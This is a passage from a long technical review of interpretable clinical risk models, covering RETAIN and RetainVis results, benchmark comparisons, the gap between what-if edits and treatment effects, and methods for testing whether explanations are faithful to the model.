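| Plain recurrent network | 0.8706 |
| Recurrent network for the visits, with attention weights from a second, backward one | 0.8717 |

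The standard deviation of each figure is about 0.01, so the last four models are hard to tell apart. RETAIN ranked patients as well as the plain recurrent network, and its score could be taken apart. Its main drawback was longer training, because it needed about 30 passes through the data, compared with about 10 for the plain network, and each pass took about the same time.

RETAIN's advantage over logistic regression is large, but only part of it can come from the order of visits. The simple neural network used the same counts as logistic regression and closed 0.036 of the 0.08 gap. A reviewer objected that the comparison used none of the standard ways to give logistic regression information about time. Separate counts for recent and older codes might have closed more of the gap.

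On a second task, predicting the diagnoses at a patient's next visit, RETAIN was slightly worse than the plain network. On average, its top five predictions included 54.3% of the actual diagnoses, compared with 55.2% for the plain network and 43.2% for logistic regression. The simple neural network reached 50.7% with totals from the last ten visits. Choi and colleagues infer that a patient's next diagnoses depend more on how often each disease has occurred than on the order in which the diseases occurred.

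The reviewers' most serious objection was to how the patients' records were selected. For each patient with heart failure, the model received the codes from the 18 months before the diagnosis. A clinic couldn't select records this way, because nobody knows the date of a future diagnosis. Doctors may also have already suspected heart failure at the last visits before the diagnosis and ordered tests for it. The reviewer who raised the objection wanted a prediction at every visit, at varying distances from the diagnosis. The published version kept the 18-month window, so the AUC of 0.87 probably overstates how well the model would do if a family doctor used it at a routine visit.

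Another reviewer worried that the input included codes for heart failure itself. The window ends at the diagnosis date, which excludes most such codes. But if a patient's first two heart-failure codes were more than 12 months apart, the diagnosis date could be no earlier than the second code, so a first code from 13 months earlier would be inside the window. This probably affected few patients.

### One patient, three records

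To show that RETAIN is interpretable, Choi and colleagues used one patient from the test set who developed heart failure. The early visits were for a skin disorder and a benign skin growth, which was removed. Later visits recorded an irregular heartbeat, heart valve disease and narrowed coronary arteries. The model gave a risk of 0.2474, with the recent heart codes contributing most and the skin codes contributing little.

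When the researchers reversed the order of the visits, so that the heart problems came first and the skin problems last, the predicted risk fell to 9.0%. The heart codes still raised the risk, but by less. Logistic regression on counts would have given both records the same risk. The test confirms that RETAIN uses the order of visits, as any working recurrent network would. It doesn't show how much less an old heart problem should count, and few cardiologists would dismiss valve disease because the patient later had a skin problem.

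In the third version, they kept the original order and added two kinds of drug from day 219 onwards, one to control heart rhythm and one to prevent blood clots. The predicted risk fell from 0.2474 to 0.2165. The drugs had negative contributions, and the positive contributions of valve disease and irregular heartbeat at the last visit also shrank. Choi and colleagues say the lower risk suggests that proper medication helps the patient, but an edited record cannot support that causal conclusion.

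This trial is also direct evidence that editing one entry changes the contributions of others, as in the worked example. But Choi and colleagues didn't delete the valve code and compare the drop in risk with the code's contribution. Doing this for many patients would have shown whether the gap between the two is usually small enough to ignore.

Two reviewers criticised the evidence on interpretability. One called it anecdotal and asked whether anyone had tested if people could interpret the predictions more easily. The other noted that it involved only one patient and no comparison with a readable model such as logistic regression. The patient was also an easy case, since the skin problems were unrelated to the heart problems and came well before them. Choi and colleagues write that RETAIN "properly" gives much attention to the heart codes, but this emphasis only shows that the contributions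 are plausible.

The model's score of 0.2474 for this patient is roughly twice the average risk in the cohort, where about 12% had heart failure. Choi and colleagues measured ranking and overall prediction error but didn't report calibration separately, so the score may not be accurate as a probability.

### Tests on other hospitals' data

A much larger test used Cerner's Health Facts database, with over 150,000 heart-failure patients and more than a million controls from nearly 400 hospitals. RETAIN reached an AUC of 0.82 and logistic regression 0.79, a gap less than half as large as on the Sutter data. When the researchers trained RETAIN at single hospitals and tested it at others, its AUC was only about 3.6% lower at the other hospitals. Performance still varied between hospitals and patient groups, so a clinic could not assume that the average would apply to it.

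RETAIN has also worked for other diseases. *Developing deep learning-based strategies to predict the risk of hepatocellular carcinoma* used it to predict liver cancer in people with fatty liver disease. Its AUC was about 0.95, roughly 0.1 higher than that of DeepHit, another deep model. The researchers believed that RETAIN did better because it used more of the patient's history. To test this, they hid all visits from the six months before the diagnosis, then from the last one, two and four years, and the AUC fell. This fits their explanation, but the AUC could also have fallen because the hidden visits were those closest to the diagnosis, when doctors may already have been investigating the liver.

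Some applications use much less data. *Predicting Postoperative Hospital Stays Using Nursing Narratives* trained RETAIN on coded nursing notes from 192 surgical patients to predict stays of ten days or more. The internal test set had 64 patients, too few to measure an AUC precisely, but the researchers also tested the model on outside data and compared it with a physician's assessment.

### How RETAIN compares in 2025 and 2026

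Researchers still use RETAIN as a standard for comparison. *MedRep* (2025) calls it a basic deep learning model that needs no pre-training, and *Time-Aware Attention for Enhanced Electronic Health Records Modeling* (2025) includes RETAIN and RetainEX among its baselines.

Two recent benchmarks include a plain recurrent network alongside RETAIN, so readers can see how much the readable design reduces predictive performance. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Representation Benchmarking in Time-Series Electronic Health Records for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, tested models on MIMIC-IV, a public collection of hospital and intensive-care records, and on EHRSHOT, a collection from Stanford. Wu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *PyHealth 2.0*, tested the models in their software toolkit on MIMIC-IV, its predecessor MIMIC-III, and eICU, another intensive-care collection. Jimeng Sun, a member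 of the PyHealth team, also co-authored RETAIN.

| Task (AUC) | RETAIN | Plain recurrent network | Best model in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care, MIMIC-IV (Chen and colleagues) | 0.790 | 0.794 | 0.857, pre-trained transformer |
| Acute conditions, MIMIC-IV (Chen and colleagues) | 0.686 | 0.691 | 0.848, boosted trees on event counts |
| Pancreatic cancer within a year, EHRSHOT (Chen and colleagues) | 0.636 | 0.622 | 0.781, boosted trees on event counts |
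| Death, MIMIC-IV (Wu and colleagues) | 0.725 | 0.748 | 0.755, Deepr |
| Death, eICU (Wu and colleagues) | 0.684 | 0.669 | 0.684, RETAIN |
| Readmission, eICU (Wu and colleagues) | 0.806 | 0.807 | 0.815, transformer |

RETAIN usually scores close to the plain recurrent network. In the full results of Wu and colleagues, it scored lower on seven of eight tasks, often by a small margin. These results may exaggerate the gap, because they trained every model for 20 passes through the data with default settings, whereas RETAIN had needed about 30 passes on the Sutter data and the plain network only 10. RETAIN also beat their transformer, which had no pre-training, on six of the eight tasks.

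RETAIN falls further behind models that use the record differently. Chen and colleagues gave it hourly measurements and left out any that were missing more than 90% of the time, while the boosted trees and the pre-trained transformer could use all recorded events, so some of the difference comes from the data rather than the design. But Du and colleagues also describe methods like RETAIN as less accurate than attention-based models, apparently meaning transformers. A team choosing a model today would have little reason to pick RETAIN for its accuracy, but might still choose it over a plain recurrent network because its score can be broken down with so little loss of accuracy.

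Some developers now use RETAIN as a component of larger systems. In *RePrompT* and *RASPER* (2026), it condenses a patient's coded history into a list of numbers, which the system combines with a language model. The contribution formula worked because RETAIN calculated the risk score as a weighted sum over the codes. Once a language model processes RETAIN's output further, the contributions no longer add up to the final prediction, so the system as a whole is opaque again.

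## Letting clinicians question and correct the model: RetainVis

RETAIN gives a doctor a list of contributions but no way to respond to it. A cardiologist who thinks the model gave too little weight to a patient's hypertension can't correct it, and one who wants to know what the risk would be without a mistaken code needs an engineer to rerun the model. To let medical experts do both themselves, Kwon and colleagues turned RETAIN into a more flexible model, RetainEX, and built the RetainVis display around it. They listed the tasks users would want to do through weekly discussions among themselves. Their group included medical experts but also the people building the system.

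### What RetainEX adds to RETAIN

RetainEX keeps RETAIN's basic arrangement, so its score still splits into one contribution per code per visit.

RETAIN's networks start at the latest visit and work back. RetainEX adds a pass from the first visit forwards, joins the two hidden states at each visit end to end, and computes the weights from the result. Kwon and colleagues compare this to a clinician who follows a history forwards to see how it developed, then backwards to look for clues. The forward pass also lets earlier visits change how much the codes at the latest visit count relative to each other, which they couldn't do in RETAIN.

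The basic version of RETAIN ignored dates. RetainEX uses the number of days since the previous visit, Δ, in three forms:

| Encoding | Gap of 7 days | Gap of 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Δ | 7 | 90 |
| 1/Δ | 0.143 | 0.011 |
| 1/ln(e + Δ) | 0.440 | 0.221 |

The reciprocal, 1/Δ, mostly separates short gaps from each other and is close to zero for anything over a few months. The logarithmic form falls much more slowly. It halves between 7 and 90 days and is still 0.192 at 180 days. Training can favour whichever form predicts best. The model includes time because several similar events in two weeks may warn of serious illness, while the same events spread over a year may not.

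These numbers affect only the weights, so a gap has no contribution of its own. If a user moves a visit from June to March, the effect appears in the contributions of the codes.

The last change is a second embedding table. RETAIN uses the columns of one table, E, both as input to the networks that compute the attention weights and as the values it multiplies by those weights to get the score. Changing the hypertension column to make hypertension count for more would therefore also change the networks' input, and α and β could change throughout the record. RetainEX uses a separate table for each purpose. A user's correction changes only the table used in the final sum, so every attention weight stays the same.

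### Correcting a contribution

To correct the model, a user selects contributions that look too small or too large. RetainEX then adjusts the second table in small steps that reduce

L = e^(−s₊ + s₋)

where s₊ is the sum of the contributions the user wants to raise and s₋ the sum of those the user wants to lower. L falls as s₊ rises and as s₋ falls. Kwon and colleagues chose an exponential because flatter functions such as tanh gave almost no push when the contributions were far from what the user wanted. Retraining worked best with 10 to 20 steps, and the whole update took less than a second.

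This formula doesn't include patients' outcomes, so the procedure moves the selected contributions in the requested direction whether or not the request is sensible. L never reaches zero, so the procedure has no natural end point, and the number of steps determines how far the contributions move.

A correction also affects other patients, because every record uses the same column of the embedding table for a given code. In the worked example for RETAIN, which uses an invented patient, the output weights are (1, 0.5) and the hypertension embedding is (1, 0.5). Hypertension contributes 0.7125 at the recent visit and 0.1125 at the older one. Suppose a user asks for hypertension to contribute more at the recent visit, and retraining moves the embedding to (1.8, 0.8). The recent contribution rises to 1.26, but the older one also rises, to 0.20, which the user didn't ask for. The predicted risk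 goes from 56% to 71% with no change to the patient's record.

Suppose another patient has hypertension at a visit with an α of 0.5 and a β of (−0.5, 0.2). Hypertension's contribution at that visit drops from −0.225 to −0.41. A request to count hypertension more heavily in one patient has made it lower the predicted risk further in another, whom the user may never look at. Keeping the attention weights fixed doesn't prevent this.

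### From a group of patients to an edited record

A RetainVis user starts with a map on which each dot is a patient. For each patient, the software adds up each code's contributions across all visits, giving one number per code, 1,400 in all. t-SNE then places patients with similar numbers close together. The model therefore scores neighbouring patients for similar reasons, though their records may differ a good deal. The 1,400 numbers also add up to the patient's score, so we should expect some clustering of high-risk patients.

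The user can replace the map's axes with, say, the contributions of hypertension and diabetes, draw a loop around a group of patients, and filter the group by age or sex. In an example from Kwon and colleagues, the user selects people aged 60 to 80 for whom both ischaemic and pulmonary heart disease raise the risk, which leaves six patients.

A summary screen shows the group's average predicted risk and the share of correct predictions. Below these, a chart plots the average contributions of nine codes over the visits leading up to the last one. The user can also open a list with one row per patient and one box per visit, coloured from blue (lowers the risk) through white to red (raises it). The colour shows the visit's total contribution, so a visit whose large positive and negative contributions cancel out looks as white as one whose contributions are all near zero.

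Choosing a patient opens a detailed view. Each code appears as a symbol whose height shows its contribution to the prediction, and a line shows how the predicted risk changed over time. The software reruns the model for each visit, using only the record up to that point, so a doctor can see when the risk began to rise.

Finally, an editor lets the user add or delete codes and drag a visit to another date. The software runs the model on the edited record and draws the new risks and contributions over the old ones. This what-if analysis shows how far the prediction would drop if someone deleted a code, which RETAIN's contributions don't show. The user can also increase a code's contribution in the same editor, but this changes the model rather than the record.

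### The Korean data and the results

Kwon and colleagues took insurance claims from a sample of about 1.4 million people, 3% of all Korean patients. The model used each patient's visits from the first half of a year to predict whether they would receive a first diagnosis of heart failure, or in a second task cataract, in the second half. The cut-off date was the same for everyone, so a clinic could reproduce it, unlike the window Choi and colleagues used for RETAIN. However, predicting a diagnosis made in the first week of July counts as a success even if the doctor had begun to suspect the disease in June.

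A "first diagnosis" in this data may not be the patient's first. Kim, Kim and Kim (2014) explain in *A guide for the utilization of Health Insurance Review and Assessment Service* that the insurance agency draws a new sample with new patient identifiers every year, so researchers can't follow anyone from one year to the next. Someone who had lived with heart failure for years but had no heart-failure code between January and June would count as a new case. Kim and colleagues also warn that providers may exaggerate diagnoses to get higher payments, or leave a diagnosis in a claim after tests have ruled it out.

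The team left out anyone with fewer than five visits, and the remaining patients averaged about 21 visits in six months. The results therefore apply to people who see a doctor nearly every week. The team matched each case with ten controls of the same sex and age group who had a similar number of visits.

| Model | Heart failure, AUC | Heart failure, average precision | Cataract, AUC | Cataract, average precision |
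|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent network (GRU) | 0.906 | 0.694 | 0.953 | 0.834 |
| RETAIN | 0.905 | 0.729 | 0.959 | 0.835 |
| RetainEX without time gaps | 0.946 | 0.769 | 0.975 | 0.870 |
| RetainEX | 0.954 | 0.818 | 0.975 | 0.878 |

RetainEX did better than RETAIN on every measure and took only about 3% longer per pass through the heart-failure data. Even the version without time gaps, which adds a second embedding table and reads the visits in both directions, improved on RETAIN. Kwon and colleagues attribute that improvement to the second table and describe the settings as otherwise identical. To know which change helped, they would have had to test each one alone, for example by training RETAIN with both reading directions and a single table.

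A cleaner comparison isolates the effect of the time gaps. Adding them raised average precision for heart failure from 0.769 to 0.818 but did little for cataract. This makes some medical sense, since cataracts develop slowly. But the difference between the two conditions could partly be chance, because there is only one result per model and no margin of error.

Success on these tasks did not extend to predicting the main illness at a patient's next visit, where the team found that RETAIN did no better than guessing the patient's most frequent diagnosis so far.

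### Jane and the missed patient

The main demonstration of RetainVis is a case study with a fictitious analyst called Jane. She loads 3,724 patients with heart failure and finds a group of 564 with an average predicted risk of 0.97. Kwon and colleagues take this as a sign that RetainEX explains these patients well. But the model was trained on 40,964 people, of whom one in eleven had heart failure, which is the same number of patients that Jane loads. Their outcomes were almost certainly used to train the model. She also has no controls on the screen, so she can't tell whether people without heart failure get similar scores for similar reasons.

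Jane then looks for failures. She finds three patients with scores below 0.5 and opens the lowest-scoring one, at 0.076. This patient has several codes she associates with heart failure, including hypertension and aspirin, towards the end of June. In May the patient had injuries to the head, leg and body, followed by prescriptions for painkillers. Jane suspects the injuries are distorting the prediction. She deletes them and the related drugs, moves the late-June events closer together, and asks for larger contributions from hypertension, bilirubin (a blood test), aspirin and ischaemic heart disease. After retraining, the score is 0.600.

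The odds increased eighteenfold, but that doesn't show that the model has improved. Jane knew that the patient had heart failure and selected codes to raise the score, which is what the retraining procedure is designed to do. She could probably have raised it by selecting the patient's joint disease instead. The 0.600 is also the score for a record that doesn't match the real patient, who did have the injuries.

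Because she changed the record and the model together, it is unclear how much each change mattered. Deleting only the injuries and keeping the original model would have been a good test of her suspicion. To check whether the correction helped, she would then need to run the retrained model on the original record and on patients it had never seen, including controls. Hypertension and aspirin are common in people who never develop heart failure, so the correction may have produced new false alarms.

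Kwon and colleagues report one result on a test set. After they retrained the model on one missed case and one false alarm, with help from medical experts, the mean predicted risk rose from 0.812 to 0.814. They describe this as an improvement in overall performance, but mean predicted risk doesn't measure performance. If a case's predicted risk goes from 0.60 to 0.61 and a control's goes from 0.50 to 0.65, the mean rises even though the model now ranks the control above the case.

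The figure of 0.812 is also odd because, with one case for every ten controls, the average risk from a well-calibrated model would be about 0.09. It may cover only patients with heart failure, or the team may have meant another measure, such as average precision, which was 0.818 in the main experiment. Either way, a change of 0.002 after a single retraining is weak evidence.

### Why a what-if result is not a treatment effect

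What-if analysis shows what the model would predict for a hypothetical record. Clinicians will often want to know what would happen to the patient instead, and the software makes the two easy to confuse. For example, Kwon and colleagues themselves suggest that users could insert a hypothetical visit with a series of treatments and check whether the predicted risk falls.

Suppose doctors prescribe a heart drug to 200 of 1,000 patients because they suspect early heart failure. Of these 200, 30% are later diagnosed with heart failure, but 40% would have been without the drug. Of the other 800, 5% are diagnosed. A model trained on these records learns to predict a 30% risk for patients on the drug and a 5% risk for the rest. If a user deletes the drug from one of the 200 records, the predicted risk falls from 30% to 5%, even though withholding the drug from that patient would raise the real risk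 from 30% to 40%.

The pneumonia model made asthma look protective because asthma patients got better treatment, whereas here a treatment looks harmful because sicker patients get it. This second effect probably explains several of the highest contributions in RetainEX, including those of the heart drugs bisoprolol and carvedilol. The CK-MB test, which detects damage to heart muscle, also has a high contribution per occurrence, probably because doctors who order it are already worried about the heart.

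The billing code for an outpatient visit by an established patient is an even stranger example. Its average contribution per patient is 0.286, higher than the 0.200 for ischaemic heart disease. Removing the code would lower the predicted risk, but cancelling the visit would not protect the heart, so what-if results are not treatment effects. The two models also seem to disagree about heart drugs. Adding them lowered the predicted risk in RETAIN's medication trial, but adding bisoprolol would probably raise it in RetainEX.

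In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) trained networks on 42.9 million hospital admissions, using basic patient and admission details and a list of what the hospital charged for on the first day, but no test results or vital signs. The networks predicted death in hospital with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.95 for a published model that used full records from two other hospitals. The comparison is rough because the patients differed, but much of what models using full records achieve could come from what doctors suspected and chose to do.

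Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe how this could mislead a doctor. She orders a test because she fears a serious condition, and the normal result reassures her. But the model predicts a high risk because she ordered the test. She then wonders what she has missed and orders more tests, which may raise the predicted risk again.

Developers can check for this problem. *Treatment Recommendations for Clinical Deterioration on the Wards* reports a separate test on patients not yet receiving the treatment in question, where the AUC usually fell by less than 0.05. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, counting only predictions made before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or cultures lowered the AUC slightly, from 0.82–0.92 at four sites to 0.80–0.90. So a model's predictions can reflect more than the doctor's suspicion,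 but someone has to test whether they do. For RetainEX, the obvious test would be to measure accuracy only in patients with no heart drugs or heart tests before July, but Kwon and colleagues don't report such a test.

Edits can also produce records that make no sense. If a user deletes hypertension but leaves three blood-pressure drugs in place, the model has to score a patient unlike almost any it was trained on, and nobody knows how good its predictions are for such patients. *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare (2025)* lists what-if analysis among the recurring designs in medical software and warns designers about such linked inputs. One of the experts who commented on the design, an intended user of these tools, interpreted it causally and liked the idea of changing a patient's drugs and doses on the screen to see the effect on blood pressure.

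A label saying "this is not a treatment effect" may not stop clinicians from assuming it is one. A team could test this with the design in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions (2022)*, which compares lay people's beliefs about causes with no AI system, with a prediction alone, and with a prediction plus a statement of what would have changed it. The same questions would work with clinicians.

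### The experts' doubts and later tools

Two experts commented on RetainVis, and both had reservations. One said that clinicians may not gain much from complex output, because to a doctor each contribution is "an additional piece of information that has to be looked at and verified", which could slow a decision instead of helping it. The other found the displays partly unintuitive and hard to interpret at first sight. Both would have preferred a system that simplifies the record, points to a few things worth discussing, as a colleague might, and shows its reasons only on request.

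This surprised Kwon and colleagues, who had expected more information to lead to more precise diagnoses. They propose the full tool for researchers exploring data and a much simpler version for clinicians. They also acknowledge that nobody has tested whether RetainVis helps users solve problems, and leave a long-term study with health professionals to future work. Two experts' comments can't replace such a study, but many clinicians who tried the interactive tool in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot (2026)* similarly found it unnecessarily complex.

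A recent successor is more careful about causal claims but has a weaker what-if function. *Visualizing and Interpreting Temporal Care Team Dynamics for Cancer Survival Risk Analysis* (Huang, Lu and Ma, 2026) uses logs of who opened or wrote which notes to predict whether cancer patients will die. A deep network estimates the risk for each week. The explanations come from a separate logistic regression fitted to the same outcomes. A slider lets the user reduce one kind of activity by up to 100%.

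When the user moves the slider, the software shifts the network's original risk estimate by an amount calculated from the regression, without rerunning the network. In one example, cutting surgery-related activity by 20% raised a patient's average risk from 86.5% to 96.9%. Rerunning the network might have given a quite different risk, so the slider tests the model less directly than an edit in RetainVis does. Huang and colleagues state that a simulated reduction is not evidence that changing a provider's involvement would change the outcome.

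The researchers demonstrated the tool at two online meetings, with 13 and 11 participants from their wider research project, including members of the team that built it. The clinicians' most useful comment was that the patients being compared should have the same cancer stage and treatment, since otherwise a difference in risk might reflect the disease and not the care team. The researchers then chose a better-matched pair for the second meeting. Participants only watched and discussed the demonstration, so there is no measure of whether anyone could use the tool correctly alone.

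Ngai, Bradbury and Homm (2026), in *Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction*, gave a what-if tool to 15 lay people, most of them with a scientific or technical background. Participants changed the age, weight and smoking status of an invented patient and watched the predicted risk of diabetes. The tool kept cholesterol fixed when weight changed, which is unrealistic. Sometimes the predicted risk rose as weight fell, and one participant said they would trust the tool more if it did what they expected. Another planned to look up whether the result was true.

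Editing inputs let people without any training notice strange behaviour in a model that a single risk score would have hidden. But they judged the model by whether it matched their expectations, so they would presumably have trusted one that confirmed a mistaken belief. If such users could also retrain the model, as in RetainVis, they might change predictions that were already right.

*Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models (2026)* describes a slower way to use clinicians' knowledge. Clinicians review the factors a model has learned and the patients it got wrong, then meet the data scientists, who turn their suggestions into new code or new instructions for the AI system that builds the model. After each round, everyone can see how the model performs on patients kept out of training, which Jane could not do when she retrained RetainEX. This check becomes less reliable with repeated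 use, because a team that keeps the changes that improve results on the same test patients gradually fits the model to them, so the final version needs to be tested on new patients.

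## Testing whether an explanation is true to the model

The lay users of the diabetes tool judged the model by whether it did what they expected, and clinicians can easily judge an explanation the same way. An explanation is plausible if it looks right to them, and faithful if it matches what drives the model's prediction. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) points out that an explanation can have either property without the other.

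### A sensible list that does not drive the score

Suppose a heart-failure model gives a patient a risk of 24%, and the software lists hypertension, diabetes and narrowed coronary arteries as the main reasons. A cardiologist would find these reasons plausible. But when an engineer deletes all three conditions and reruns the model, the predicted risk falls only to 22%. When the engineer restores them and instead deletes an order for an ultrasound scan of the heart, a blood test for heart strain and a referral to a cardiologist, the predicted risk falls to 8%.

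The score therefore mostly reflects a doctor's existing suspicion of heart failure, but the cardiologist may take it as independent support. Another patient with the same conditions whose doctor hasn't ordered anything yet would get a risk of about 8%, and the list of reasons wouldn't reveal the problem.

Conversely, a faithful explanation can look absurd. If a model relies on the billing code for an outpatient visit, as RetainEX seems to, a faithful explanation has to list that code. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) adds that an explanation of a wrong prediction is still faithful if it accurately shows the basis for that prediction. So neither a doctor's approval nor the patient's later diagnosis can establish whether an explanation is faithful. That requires experiments on the model, which are also the best protection against the plausible but false explanations Lipton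 warned about.

### Deleting the highlighted codes

The engineer's experiment is the most direct test. Researchers often summarise it with two numbers, which Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, used to compare explanations of models trained on hospital records. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted probability after deleting the entries that the explanation highlights. Sufficiency is the drop after deleting everything else, so, despite its name, a low value is better. They multiply comprehensiveness by one minus sufficiency to get a single score. For the invented patient, the results could be:

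| Highlighted entries | Risk without them | Risk with only them | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three conditions | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.017 |
| Two test orders and the referral | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.154 |

A tester also needs to delete three entries at random for comparison. If that lowers the predicted risk just as much, the explanation does not show which entries matter.

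A large drop in this patient's score when the highlighted entries are removed shows that together they affect the score. It doesn't show that the explanation ranked them correctly. In RETAIN, the drop can also differ from the sum of the entries' contributions, because removing entries changes the attention weights.

A small drop is harder to interpret. If a record contains one code for valve disease and another for a valve repair, either one may be enough for the model to predict the same risk. Deleting one code would then change nothing, even though deleting both could halve the predicted risk. Testers should therefore delete related codes as a group as well as one at a time.

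The edited record may also be unlike anything in the training data. This is especially likely when measuring sufficiency, which can reduce a record of a hundred codes to three. Some of the change in risk may then be due to the unusual record rather than the importance of the missing codes.

Some researchers delete attention weights instead of inputs. *CVTA* (2026) tests a model for irregular time series by setting the three largest attention weights to zero, rescaling the rest and measuring how much the prediction error changes. It then repeats the test with the three smallest. Removing the smallest barely changed the error, and the paper concludes that the weights are faithful. This result supports the claim that the largest weights matter more than the smallest, but not the order of the weights in between. The change in error is also a poor measure of faithfulness, because a model might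 rely heavily on a misleading variable and predict no less accurately without it. Measuring the change in the prediction would be better.

### Retraining from another random start

Training a network begins with random numbers, so two runs on the same patients produce different models. A team can train five models, explain each model's predictions for the same patients, and compare how the explanations rank the codes.

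Kendall's tau is a common measure of agreement between two rankings. It is the share of code pairs that the rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Four codes make six pairs, so if five pairs agree and one does not, tau is 5/6 − 1/6, or about 0.67. Identical rankings score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0.

Results on medical data vary widely. *High‐Fidelity Synthetic Data Replicates Clinical Prediction Performance in a Million‐Patient Diabetes Cohort* reports a median above 0.9 for a version of tau that weights the top of the ranking more heavily. This is encouraging, but the researchers varied the patients used for training rather than the random start, and they compared only how models ranked inputs overall. Two models could rank inputs similarly overall and still give different reasons for one patient's score.

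Studies of genetic data found much less agreement. *A comparative analysis of graph neural networks and classical machine learning* describes five networks that predict antibiotic resistance from bacterial genomes, each trained from a different random start. On average, two networks shared only 24 of their 50 most important genes. In *A systematic evaluation of explainable AI methods*, which covers cancer survival and gene activity, stability depended heavily on the explanation method. One method shuffles an input's values between patients and measures the loss of accuracy. Its lists of the top 100 genes overlapped barely more than they would by chance, with a median of about 0.02 on a scale where 1 means identical lists. Methods that trace the prediction back through the network were far more stable. Models with thousands of genes as inputs probably have more interchangeable predictors than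 a heart-failure model with 615 codes, so these figures may be too pessimistic for medical records.

A retrained model may use different codes from the original, so their explanations can differ and still both be faithful. The explanation method may also be random, as it was in the bacterial study. Running it twice on the same model would show how much of the variation comes from the method.

Agreement doesn't prove faithfulness either, since a program that listed hypertension, diabetes and age for every patient would be perfectly stable. Stability still matters because a hospital that retrains its model every year might give a patient different reasons for the same risk, and a doctor who had discussed the first set with the patient would want to know that they had changed.

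### Comparing explanation methods, and SHAP

A third test applies several methods to one prediction from one model. The best-known method is SHAP, which the doctors in Pavia preferred. It borrows a rule from game theory, the Shapley value, for dividing a payment among people who earned it together. SHAP adds the codes to an empty record one at a time, notes how much each raises the prediction, and averages over every possible order of adding them:

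share of code i = average over all orders of [prediction just after adding i − prediction just before]

An invented model gives an empty record a risk of 10%, adds 20 percentage points if the record has a code for valve disease, valve repair or both, and adds 5 points for hypertension. A patient with all three codes therefore has a risk of 35%. When the codes are added to an empty record one at a time, valve disease adds 20 points in the half of the possible orders where it comes before valve repair, and nothing in the rest. Its share is the average, 10 points. Valve repair also gets 10 points, and hypertension gets 5. The shares add up to the 25 points by which the patient's risk exceeds that of an empty record.

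Deleting one code at a time ranks hypertension first, whereas SHAP ranks it last. Removing either valve disease or valve repair alone leaves the risk at 35%, but removing hypertension lowers it to 30%. Both calculations are correct. SHAP divides the whole prediction among the codes, while deletion shows how the prediction would change if one code were missing. A doctor checking whether a code is a mistake needs the deletion result.

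SHAP is also slow. Twenty codes can form more than a million combinations, so the software usually tests only a sample and estimates the rest. Fan and colleagues estimated that explaining the predictions for all 137,778 patients in one of their datasets would take 300 hours.

Disagreements like this are common, and *Order in the Court* (2021) studied them by comparing several methods, including attention. The Australian clinicians were hardly bothered when they saw two mismatched lists, so developers can't count on users to report the problem.

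Fan and colleagues used deletion to score six explanation methods on the MIMIC-IV hospital records, to find out which ones to trust. They trained three networks to predict death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. They tested each method on all nine pairs of network and task, except the method that needs an attention layer, which they tested on six. They also included a baseline that highlighted entries at random.

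| Method | How it scores an entry | Pairs in which it beat random highlighting |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | Combines attention weights with the prediction's sensitivity to them | 6 of 6 |
| Integrated gradients | Adds up the prediction's sensitivity on the way from an empty record to the real one | 9 of 9 |
| SHAP | Averages the entry's effect over different orders | 9 of 9 |
| GIM | Follows sensitivity back through the network, with corrections for attention layers | 7 of 9 |
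| DeepLIFT | Traces differences from a baseline record back through each layer | 6 of 9 |
| LIME | Fits a simple linear model to predictions for altered copies of the record | 6 of 9 |

LIME and DeepLIFT each did worse than random highlighting in a third of their tests, which should worry anyone who has used them to justify a prediction to a doctor. Gradient-weighted attention did best overall. It beat integrated gradients in four of six pairs of model and task, and ran about 15 times faster. It did poorly only on length of stay with a transformer that had learned the task badly.

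The comparison used only about 1,000 randomly chosen samples because SHAP and LIME were too slow for more. The win counts also don't show how large the differences were. And since deletion decided the winners, a method could have lost partly because it measures something else, as SHAP does in the example with the two valve codes.

Agreement between two explanation methods is only limited evidence that either is true to the model. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT both compare the patient with a baseline record, so a badly chosen baseline could distort both explanations in the same way. Disagreement is more informative because the team can use it to choose which patients to examine by deletion.

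### Planting a known signal

The first three tests have no known correct answer to compare an explanation against. A team can create one by building records in which it decides what causes the outcome. For instance, it could take real records, add an invented code to a random half of them, and replace the outcomes with simulated ones, so that 40% of patients with the code develop the disease and 5% of the others do. It would then train the model on these records and check whether the explanations rank the invented code first in patients who have it.

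Real codes such as hypertension serve as decoys because they have no effect on the simulated outcomes. A method that still ranks hypertension highly is producing plausible explanations rather than faithful ones. The team must first confirm that the model has learned the planted rule, by adding and removing the rule's code and checking how the prediction changes. Otherwise, a failure might come from the model rather than the explanation.

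In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) labelled short biographies as male or female purely by their pronouns. Models could reach 100% accuracy with the pronouns, but at best 72.6% when these were hidden. A model with perfect accuracy must therefore have used the pronouns.

Researchers including Lipton knew which words mattered, so they could show that attention weights can mislead. A model can give very little attention to words that its predictions still depend on. In a related task, they showed people the attention weights of a model that used gender to predict occupations, and the weights led people to believe that the model did not use gender.

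A planted signal tests the explanation method on a specially trained model, not on the model the clinic will use. The signal is also much simpler than a disease, so a method that finds one strong code may fail when ten weak ones interact. Fully synthetic patients also differ from real ones. In the million-patient diabetes cohort, agreement between rankings from models trained on synthetic patients and those from models trained on real patients was 0.71 to 0.76, clearly lower than the agreement among models trained on real patients. Planting the signal in real records partly avoids this problem.

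### The dispute over attention

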